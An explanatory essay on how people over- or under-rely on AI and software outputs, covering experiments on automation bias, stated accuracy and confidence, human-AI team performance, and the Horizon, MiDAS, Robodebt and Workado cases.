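*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial that tested whether doctors trained to use AI would still be misled by its errors. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases.

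About 70 percent of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnoses, reasoning and proposed next steps. Scores averaged 84.9 percent with error-free advice and 73.3 percent with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice.

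These averages include three cases where both groups received good advice. If the whole difference came from the other three cases, flawed advice lowered the score on each of those by about 28 points.

Automation bias was probably not the only cause, however. A doctor who recognised the flawed advice and ignored it would still have had to solve those cases alone, while a doctor in the other group had the correct answer in front of her. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show how much of the difference came from bad advice and how much from the lack of good advice. It does show that the doctors' performance still depended on the quality of the advice after they had taken the course. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, doctors who also saw accuracy information and warning signals scored 7.6 points higher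 than those who saw only the recommendations.

### A chatbot with the tempting answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) did include people without advice. Three experiments with a total of 1,372 people used seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

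In the first experiment, 121 people answered alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer about half of the time and the tempting wrong answer the rest of the time, always with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions, and they followed 92.7 percent of its correct answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones.

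| | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, correct answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, wrong answer | 31.5% |

The 79.8 percent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have chosen the tempting answer without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure, but it includes people who never opened the chat. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points among people who consulted the chatbot, assuming that they would otherwise have done as well as people without one and that those who never opened the chat were unaffected.

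People with the chatbot were also more confident, at 77 percent compared with 65.3 percent for those without it. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the chatbot gave more wrong answers, so users can't rely on how certain they feel to decide when to check its answers.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the machine's answer instead of working one out. Two more experiments tested when it happens. In one, people had only 30 seconds per question, which should have made them rely on the chatbot more if they were mainly saving effort. They consulted it slightly less often than without the limit and followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3 percent of the time, compared with 74.6 percent without the limit). This is only weak evidence against the effort-saving explanation, because asking a chatbot also takes time.

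The last experiment supports this explanation. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers and followed 92.2 percent of its correct ones, compared with 20 percent and 87.6 percent in the control group. Because they followed more of the correct answers too, they seem to have checked more carefully rather than just become more suspicious. But they still accepted most of the wrong answers.

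People who reported more trust in AI in general used the chatbot more and followed more of its wrong answers. This fits the machine heuristic, though some of them may have had good experiences with chatbots.

### Not noticing skewed training data

People who think machines are neutral can also be expected to overlook signs of bias. Sundar and two colleagues tested this in three online experiments with 769 people, described in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025). They showed participants pictures supposedly used to train a system to recognise emotions. In one version, nearly all the happy faces were white and nearly all the unhappy faces were black, so the system could have learned to judge emotion by race. In another, all the faces were white. The researchers then asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally.

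Most participants noticed no bias, according to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. Black participants were more likely to perceive bias when all the unhappy faces were black.

Participants did judge the system to be biased once they saw it classify white faces well and black faces badly, and they paid little attention to the training pictures. Sundar says in Rogers's article that many still attributed the errors to a one-time failure.

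The experiments varied the faces and the system's performance but did not compare the machine with a person who had learned from the same pictures. People might have overlooked the problem in that case too, either because they did not know how examples affect what a learner picks up or because they were looking at the expressions. The results are therefore compatible with the machine heuristic, but they do not test it directly.

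### When people reject the machine

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people often prefer a worse human forecaster to a better statistical model. In the first of five studies, 361 people used information from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Before the paid part, some practised on 15 students and saw their own errors, some saw a model's errors, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus.

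People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, although choosing it would have earned them more on average. The table shows their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What people had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own forecasts | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's forecasts | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

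Seeing the model's errors significantly lowered people's confidence in it, but seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves. Across all five studies, 83 percent of those who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts had seen the model do better. They were still less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. The result was the same when people chose between the model and another participant's forecasts, and in a different task where the human forecasts had nearly twice as much error as the model's.

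The model's forecasts were off by an average of 23 percentile points, which may well have been worse than people expected, so they had reason to trust it less. But they were wrong to reject it for something even less accurate.

In other experiments, people preferred algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report in *Algorithm Appreciation* that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The effect was weaker when people weighed the algorithm against their own judgment, and when they were professional forecasters. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people were more willing to bet on the model over a stranger's judgment than over their own. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, people didn't always take a chatbot's good advice.

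### How one expectation could produce both results

In Dietvorst and colleagues' table, people who had seen no errors had more confidence in the model than in themselves. Logg and colleagues describe appreciation of algorithms, and Dietvorst and colleagues describe aversion to them. These may therefore be two stages of the same process, in which people start with high expectations of a machine, accept its output while its errors are hidden, and lose confidence when they see it fail.

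Suppose someone is 95 percent sure that a machine is excellent, with an error rate of 1 percent, and thinks it otherwise has an error rate of 30 percent. She is also 95 percent sure that a colleague is competent, but allows competent people an error rate of 20 percent and incompetent ones 30 percent. She then sees each of them make one mistake. By Bayes' rule, her confidence that the machine is excellent should fall to

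0.95 × 0.01 / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.30) ≈ 39%

Her confidence that the colleague is competent should fall only to about 93 percent. The same mistake from the machine is much more surprising because she expected it to make so few.

This would help explain why chatbot users followed so much wrong advice. Most of them did not learn during the experiment which answers were wrong, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the correct result after every practice forecast. In Shaw and Nave's last experiment, the group that got feedback rejected wrong answers about twice as often, but still followed most of them. That group was also paid for correct answers, which may have made people more careful. The same process would explain why biased performance had a much stronger effect than biased training data in the Penn State experiments.

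But few of these people seem to have expected perfection. Those who had not seen the business-school model rated their confidence in it at about 3 out of 5, and Skitka's students thought their computer was often wrong. People also sometimes trust a human expert more than software from the start. It may be more accurate to say that people expect a machine to repeat its mistakes but think a person can learn from them. Neither explanation fits Sundar's observation that many people dismiss an error as a one-time failure, so how people interpret an error probably matters as much as whether they see it.

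### Planted errors and real ones

Researchers plant errors because real ones may be too rare to study in an hour. The computer in the flight task failed on 12 percent of events, the mammography advice was wrong for 30 percent of the test images, and the doctors and chatbot users received wrong advice in about half of the cases. With *e* again standing for the error rate,

accuracy in use = (1 − *e*) × accuracy with right advice + *e* × accuracy with wrong advice

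For the first chatbot experiment, this gives an accuracy of about 51 percent when half of the chatbot's answers are wrong. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was wrong 5 percent of the time, their accuracy would be 69 percent. People working alone were right 45.8 percent of the time, so even the deliberately bad chatbot helped slightly. Its benefit would have disappeared if about 64 percent of its answers had been wrong. On easier questions, which people rarely get wrong by themselves, a much lower error rate would cancel the benefit.

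The same calculation for the flight task gives a limit of about one failure in five events, assuming equal numbers of missed events and wrong instructions. An experiment with many planted errors can therefore greatly exaggerate the total harm from automation bias, or make a helpful system look harmful.

By contrast, the experiments may underestimate how often people follow a wrong output when errors are rare. Someone who notices several errors in an hour will probably become more careful, while a radiologist who has agreed with a system for months may hardly check it. This explanation depends on participants noticing the planted errors, and the chatbot users' steady confidence suggests that many did not.

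How often people catch errors also depends on the kind of error. Shaw and Nave chose wrong answers that people find tempting, and the advice given to the doctors contained errors that the researchers had written. A real system might make errors that are easier to spot, such as a diagnosis that contradicts the patient's age, or errors that even an expert would miss. To estimate the harm in a particular hospital, researchers would have to collect the system's actual mistakes and find out how many the staff catch.

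## Does knowing a system's accuracy help people rely on it sensibly?

Knowing a system's accuracy should help people who accept wrong output because they overestimate the system, or reject good output because they underestimate it. In experiments, people respond to an accuracy figure, but they respond more to a few results they have seen for themselves. Even someone who knows the exact figure can't use it to tell which outputs are wrong.

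### Predicting second dates

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people on Mechanical Turk to predict, for each of 40 real speed dates, whether one of the daters would want to meet the other again. People read about that dater, including how he or she had rated the other, and made a prediction. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own.

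The researchers told some people nothing about the model's accuracy. They told others that it had been right about 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent of the people in a large data set. These statements were true, because the researchers had trained a model with each of these accuracies, but all the models made the same predictions for the 40 dates. Any difference between the groups therefore came from the figure. The researchers used two measures of how far people followed the model:

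agreement fraction = final predictions that match the model's / all predictions

switch fraction = changes to the model's prediction / initial disagreements with the model

On the first 20 dates, people followed the model more often if they had read that it was 90 or 95 percent accurate. According to He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, their final predictions matched the model's about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 75 percent for people who had read a figure of 60 or 70 percent or no figure. The stated accuracy explained only about 4 percent of the variation in how often people agreed with the model and 6 percent of the variation in how often they switched to its prediction. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct prediction had no significant effect.

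### A few results count for more than the figure

After 20 dates, everyone learned their own accuracy and the model's, which was 80 percent in every group. On the remaining dates, the stated figure accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in either measure. Every group now agreed with the model more often, even people who had expected 95 percent. Yin and colleagues think people compared the model's score with their own, since only 68 of the 1,994 had matched or beaten it.

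Two further experiments varied the score that people saw after the first 20 dates.

| Experiment | People | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy | Effect of the stated figure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,994 | None, 60, 70, 90 or 95% | 80% | Small |
| Second | 757 | 60 or 90% | 55% | Not significant |
| Second | 757 | 60 or 90% | 100% | People followed the model more with the higher figure |
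| Third | 1,042 | 50 or 90% | 55, 80 or 100% | People followed the model more with the higher figure |

In the third experiment, people also followed the model more if they had seen it perform better, whichever accuracy figure they had read. Unlike in the second experiment, the stated figure still affected how much people followed the model after they had seen it score 55 percent. The researchers suspect this is because the stated figures were further apart, at 50 and 90 percent instead of 60 and 90.

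It makes sense to give weight to a model's results in use, because the test data may have differed from the cases it handles there. But 20 cases are very few. A model with a true accuracy of 80 percent has about a one in five chance of scoring 70 percent or lower on them.

Outside an experiment, users may not be told a model's accuracy. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people without this information relied more on a model that agreed with them where they felt confident. This makes a model that shares its users' mistakes look good. The effect disappeared once people learned the model's overall accuracy.

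People's impressions of a system's accuracy can also change over time. In Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan's *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026), people who reviewed a system for finding objects in pictures thought it became less accurate, while people who reviewed one for identifying the topic of a text thought it became more accurate. Neither system's accuracy had changed. People can at least use a reliable accuracy figure to correct such impressions.

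### Does it help to understand the figure?

People might ignore an accuracy figure because percentages mean little to them. To test this, He and colleagues had 281 people decide on ten loan applications with advice from a system. Its stated accuracy was 75 percent, and its advice was correct for seven of the ten applications. Some people saw only the advice, others also saw the accuracy figure, and a third group saw the figure with a comparison, for example that the system was about as accurate as a five-day weather forecast.

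| What people saw | People | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 87 | 54% |
| Advice and accuracy | 92 | 55% |
| Advice, accuracy and a comparison | 102 | 48% |

Neither the figure nor the comparison significantly changed how much people relied on the system. People who were familiar with the subject of the comparison said they understood the system better, although the researchers did not test their understanding directly, but they did not rely on it any better. Comparisons also did not improve reliance in a second experiment with 248 people.

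Anyone who accepted all the advice would have been right 70 percent of the time. In a pilot study, people without advice were right only 43 percent of the time. He and colleagues think participants overestimated their own skill. Yin and colleagues suggest having people make some predictions themselves before they use a model. This would help only if they also learned how many they got right.

Newer studies have found similar results. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) reports that people delegated too little to AI systems even when they had full information about the systems' quality. General warnings may also do little to reduce trust. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) tested disclaimers on AI advice and found that people generally considered the advice credible whichever disclaimer they saw, rating their trust at 3.94 out of 5 on average.

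### What a user can do with an average

Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time and a user working alone is right 75 percent of the time. If she can't tell which outputs are wrong, her best policy is to accept all of them. She will then be right 90 percent of the time, but she will also follow all of the model's errors. If she followed the model only 90 percent of the time, to match its accuracy, and used her own answer in a random tenth of cases, her accuracy would fall to 88.5 percent.

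Disagreeing with a model is not a good enough reason to overrule it. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, its user answers 75 percent correctly on her own, and their errors are independent. The model is right and she is wrong in 0.9 × 0.25 = 22.5 percent of cases, and the reverse is true in 0.1 × 0.75 = 7.5 percent. When they disagree, the model is therefore right three times out of four.

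Now suppose she has some sense of when an output is wrong, and so doubts 60 percent of the model's errors but also 10 percent of its correct outputs.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Model right | Model wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She doubts the output | 90 | 60 | 150 | 60% |
| She does not doubt it | 810 | 40 | 850 | 95% |

An output that she doubts is still right 60 percent of the time. Replacing it with her own answer helps only if she is right more often than that on such questions. If she is right 75 percent of the time on them too, replacing the outputs she doubts raises her overall accuracy to about 92 percent. But the questions that confuse the model may also be hard for her. If she gets only half of them right, her overall accuracy falls to 88.5 percent, which is lower than if she had ignored her doubts.

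Her doubts are more useful for deciding what to check. Of the outputs she doubts, 40 percent are wrong, compared with about 5 percent of the rest. If she asked an expert about those 150 cases, she could catch 60 of the model's 100 errors.

### Some overreliance is rational

Researchers usually define overreliance as accepting a wrong output. By this definition, the user who can't recognise errors overrelies on the model 100 times in 1,000, even though she chose the best policy available to her.

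Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 used a newer pair of measures, which count only the cases where either the person or the system was right at first, but not both:

relative AI reliance = wrong answers the person corrected by following the system / cases where the person was wrong at first and the system was right

relative self-reliance = right answers the person kept / cases where the person was right at first and the system was wrong

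Someone who accepts all of an AI's advice scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance. Together, these scores show that she does not separate good advice from bad, but not whether she had any way to do so. Sixteen of the 22 studies measured the accuracy of people's final decisions, which does not show either of these things.

A low self-reliance score does not by itself show that a user is careless. Most participants in the speed-dating and loan experiments would have made better decisions if they had accepted more of the advice, even though that would have meant accepting more wrong advice too.

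This defence does not cover people who could easily have found the error. The students in the flight simulator had gauges that were always right, but many still followed the computer. It also does not apply when one kind of error is much worse than another. A doctor may be right to order a cancer test despite the contrary prediction of a model that is usually correct.

### When people and AI do better together

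If people could recognise a system's errors, they should do better with it than they or the system would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this using results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reported the differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

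People working with AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second result varied with the circumstances.

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |
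| People chose between given options | −0.27 |
| People created something, such as a text or picture | +0.19 (not significant) |

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the importance of relative skill with two tasks from the same study, in which the AI was equally accurate.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

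The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The bird result supports this. People scored above the 73 to 81 percent they would have got by choosing at random between their own answer and the AI's, so they must have been able to tell, at least some of the time, which answer was better. The hotel review result doesn't require this ability, because people would have scored 69 percent by accepting the AI's answer in a random 78 percent of cases.

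In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results provide little evidence about other ways of working together. Most of the experiments also measured average performance. Keeping a person involved could lower the average and still be worthwhile if it prevents a few very harmful errors.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results reported how the AI performed on its own, so the second figure is based on far less evidence. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways too. AI agents selected the papers and extracted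 the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

Combining several independent answers can work better than asking one person to judge the AI's advice. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining people and AI models were more accurate than either alone. People and AI models made different errors, which partly cancelled out.

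### Confidence in each answer

A system can give its users more information by stating how likely each answer is to be right. Suppose the 90 percent accurate model reports 98 percent confidence in 800 of its 1,000 answers and 58 percent in the other 200, and is right at those rates. The user can accept the 800 and answer the rest herself. If she gets 75 percent of those right, her overall accuracy will be 93.4 percent.

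Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the speed-dating task with 1,224 people and showed them the model's confidence in each prediction. Higher confidence made people think a prediction was more likely to be right, but did not reliably make them follow it. The accuracy they had observed on the first 20 dates had a much larger effect on whether they followed the model.

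However, each person saw only low confidence (50 to 80 percent) or only high confidence (80 to 100 percent). The experiment therefore tested whether people follow a more confident model, and provides weaker evidence on whether they can use confidence to decide in which cases to follow it. Ignoring confidence may also not have hurt their decisions much, because for three of the four models it was only weakly related to whether a prediction was right.

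In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors used a simulated assistant whose confidence was well calibrated and varied from case to case, but their reliance on it still depended on their general trust in it. In cases where the doctor had first chosen a different diagnosis, doctors accepted 26 percent of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower, and they rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 percent otherwise. The researchers did not assign trust levels at random, so less skilled doctors may have trusted the assistant more.

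In further experiments with doctors and laypeople, the assistant gave reasons for its answer when a user's trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 percent.

Confidence scores help even an attentive user only if they distinguish the system's right answers from its wrong ones, and those of the most accurate agent in the Princeton tests barely did. If the 90 percent accurate model reported 90 percent confidence in every answer, the user would learn nothing beyond its average accuracy. If it reported 98 percent for the 200 doubtful answers too, she would accept 84 errors that she might have avoided.

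## How do organisations and courts come to accept a machine's word?

A user who doubts an output can check it or ask someone else, but she has less freedom to do so when her organisation's procedures treat the output as correct and leave the person accused to prove otherwise. Such procedures harmed many thousands of people in Britain, Michigan and Australia. All three systems were ordinary software that followed rules people had written, rather than machine learning, so the belief that a machine must be right is older than the current kind of AI.

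### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, in its British branches. Self-employed subpostmasters run most of these branches. If a branch held less cash than it should have according to Horizon, the software showed a shortfall. The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters repay these shortfalls, and many were prosecuted for theft or false accounting. In England and Wales the Post Office brought the prosecutions itself, so the organisation that relied on Horizon also decided whether Horizon's figures justified a criminal charge.

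Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, blamed the software for her shortfalls. In 2010 a jury convicted her of theft. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that subpostmasters like her were not IT experts and lacked the forensic accounting skills to find a fault in the system.

In 2019, in a case brought by more than 500 subpostmasters, the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal overturned Misra's conviction and 38 others in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more.

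### The presumption that computers work

A change in English law in 2000 made these prosecutions easier. Until then, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allowed a computer's statement as evidence only if someone showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the statement. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, provisionally proposed repealing the section in 1995 and recommended it in 1997, according to Christie (2023). It reasoned that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by data entered wrongly. Horizon's errors were not obvious, because a false shortfall in the accounts looks the same as one caused by theft.

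The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that, under the rule that replaced section 69, courts presume that a computer was operating correctly. This presumption is rebuttable. If the accused can show that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution must prove that it worked.

This burden is light in principle, since raising a doubt is enough, but the evidence for a doubt is usually in error logs and software records that the accused does not have. Computer Weekly reports that in the Horizon cases the party without access to the system had to say what was wrong with it, while the Post Office, which had access through Fujitsu, had no similar duty to reveal what might be unreliable. The accused can ask the court for the records, but courts often refuse to order disclosure when the parties dispute computer evidence, according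 to *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) from IALS, a legal research institute in London. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, argued in the House of Lords that the presumption in effect reverses the criminal burden of proof in some cases (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

The presumption can also lead to a statistical mistake. Suppose 10,000 branches use an accounting program for a year. In 20 of them someone steals money, and in another 20 a software fault creates a false shortfall. The program is correct for 99.8 percent of the branches, but half of the shortfalls it reports are false. A court sees only branches with reported shortfalls, so it can infer very little about the case in front of it from the program's general reliability.

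Keeping section 69 might not have protected the subpostmasters. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills had been working, because she knew how they operated. The Post Office could easily have met that standard, and a Fujitsu engineer gave evidence supporting Horizon at Misra's trial. Section 69 would still have required the Post Office to offer some proof that Horizon was working, though a signed certificate could have been enough.

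### Reform in 2026

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption that computers work correctly. It suggested that any reform should cover only evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the results of automated fraud detection. The reform would exclude text messages, photographs, phone extraction reports and breathalyser readings. Excluding breathalyser readings is odd, because a breathalyser calculates a result rather than just recording something, and that result can convict a driver.

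In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69. In March she proposed a milder amendment that would have abolished the presumption. Under it, a court could have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts work, and Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

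Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters for years, has replied to opponents who fear that a stricter law would slow the courts down. In the reply, recorded by Parallel Parliament, he cited a letter from the minister herself, according to which France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to pass formal tests, and India has a strict statutory procedure for authentication. He said that criminal justice in those countries had not ground to a halt. This is a good answer to the claim that stricter rules are unworkable, but it does not show that courts there catch more faulty evidence.

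The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft amendments on 1 May 2026 for ministers to discuss with the peers. Its members worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). Computer evidence is common in, for example, driving offences, which the courts handle in large numbers.

The draft is much narrower than the amendment it replaced. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes it as encouraging compliance with conditions that are already law. One of these, section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, requires proof that the information a person put into a machine was accurate, but expressly does not affect the presumption about the machine itself. The next set of changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the committee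 made on 29 June, did not include the draft. Neither the new Act nor those rules removed the presumption that had helped to convict the subpostmasters.

The Post Office is opposing the first appeal over Capture, the program some branches used before Horizon. Parallel Parliament quotes Lord Beamish, who exposed the Capture cases, as saying that the subpostmaster in the case has died and that her elderly husband now faces a longer wait.

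The United States has been just as hesitant. A proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would apply the standards for expert witnesses to machine-generated evidence that a party presents without an expert. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules revised the proposal but decided to study it further instead of recommending it (*Report to the Standing Committee*, 2026).

Machine learning makes it harder to apply the English presumption that a computer was "operating properly". An accounting program that reports a shortfall that doesn't exist is malfunctioning, but a face recognition program that returns the wrong person at a low threshold is doing what its developers built it to do. A court could therefore correctly presume that the face recognition program was operating properly and still learn nothing about whether the match is right.

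### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud. The system compared claims for unemployment benefit with employers' wage records. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that people had stopped using when their benefits ended. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, MiDAS could issue a finding of fraud without staff reviewing the case. The claimant then owed the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

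MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud in less than two years, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency stopped making automatic findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the old ones. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the agency had overturned 20,965 of the first 22,427 findings it checked, or 93 percent. The full review overturned nearly 70 percent of fraud cases, and the agency was to refund $20.8 million, according to *UIA to refund $20.8M* from SBAM, a Michigan business association.

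| Findings reviewed | Number | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer alone, full review | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases in the full review | 62,784 | 70% |

The well-known figure of 93 percent describes only the first batch. If that batch is part of the later total, about three quarters of the remaining computer-only findings were also wrong. Precision in the first batch was about 7 percent, the same as for the face recognition cameras in Cardiff, but officers in Cardiff looked at each alert before anyone acted on it.

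A reversal did not always mean that the claimant owed nothing. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said that in most of the reversed cases that investigators had handled, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. That explanation reveals a basic fault in the system, because fraud requires intent and a comparison of wage records can't establish what a claimant intended.

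Many findings resulted simply from averaging wages. In May 2017, with about half of the investigators' cases reviewed, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency reported that 72 percent of the reversals involved averaged wages (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). Employers report wages by quarter, not by week. Suppose a woman earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits. Averaging makes it look as if she earned about $460 in every week of the quarter, including the seven in which she truthfully reported no wages.

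The investigators' findings were wrong about half as often as the computer's, but this does not show that they caught half of its mistakes, because MiDAS may have sent them different kinds of cases. Where they relied on the same averaged wages as the computer, their review was not an independent check.

Nobody had appealed any of the 62,784 cases in the full review. An agency that assumed a finding was correct because nobody had appealed it would have counted all of them as successes. In February 2017 the Michigan agency settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to keep the reforms it had made since it stopped automatic findings (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017)).

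### Robodebt

The Australian government made the same averaging mistake nationwide. Its welfare agency pays benefits according to what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records show earnings over a longer period, often a whole year. From 2015, in a scheme later known as Robodebt, the government divided annual earnings by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with what people had reported.

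Suppose a man earns $26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. He correctly reports no income. In this invented example, the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150.

average income = 26,000 / 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

false debt = 13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = $5,525

He owes nothing, because his actual income was zero in every fortnight he claimed for. Averaging is reliable only if someone earns about the same all year, and people who need unemployment benefit for part of a year usually don't.

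Before Robodebt, staff who noticed a discrepancy could ask the employer for details. The scheme left that work to recipients, who had to find payslips that were sometimes years old. If they couldn't, or did not reply, the agency used their average income. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based only on this average was unlawful. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021), it put the unlawful debts at no less than A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

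Robodebt's arithmetic was correct, so testers who compared its outputs with the averaging rule would have measured an accuracy of 100 percent. Horizon failed because of faults in the software, but Robodebt, and to a large extent MiDAS, failed because officials took a correct calculation as proof of something it could not show. Checking that the program ran properly would have helped the subpostmasters, but not most of the people in Michigan and Australia.

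In all three cases, the organisation could make accusations easily, and the people accused had difficulty disproving them. Many people gave in. Some subpostmasters pleaded guilty or covered the shortfalls with their own money, and some welfare recipients paid debts they did not owe. Officials could take each payment or guilty plea as further evidence that the system was right.

### Accuracy as a sales claim

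An organisation may also accept a system because of what the seller says about it. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against Workado, the seller of a tool for detecting text written by AI. Unlike the three government and Post Office systems, this tool was a learned model. Workado advertised it as 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC, independent tests found that it was 53 percent accurate on general text, because it was trained only on academic writing.

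Workado's customers were therefore exposed to a distribution shift that its advertising did not mention. The difference matters to anyone whose writing the tool flags. Suppose a teacher uses it on essays, one in 20 of which is AI-written, and the tool is equally accurate on AI-written and human-written essays. At 98 percent accuracy, about 72 percent of the essays it flags would be AI-written. At 53 percent, fewer than 6 percent would be, barely more than the 5 percent expected if the teacher picked essays at random.

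The FTC's order, which became final in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about how well such products work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them. This puts the burden of proof on the seller, who can run the tests, whereas the English presumption puts it on an accused person, who can't. But the FTC acts after customers have bought the product, and it protects the teacher who paid for the tool more directly than the student whose essay the tool flags.

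Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that critics, like companies, often assume deployed systems work. These critics ask whether a system is fair or respects privacy without first asking whether it does its job. Some systems are built for an impossible task, such as judging a person's character from a face. Others fail because of bad design, because conditions change after deployment, or because the seller has exaggerated what they can do. The researchers recommend using existing law, such as consumer protection and product liability, to make companies show that their products work.

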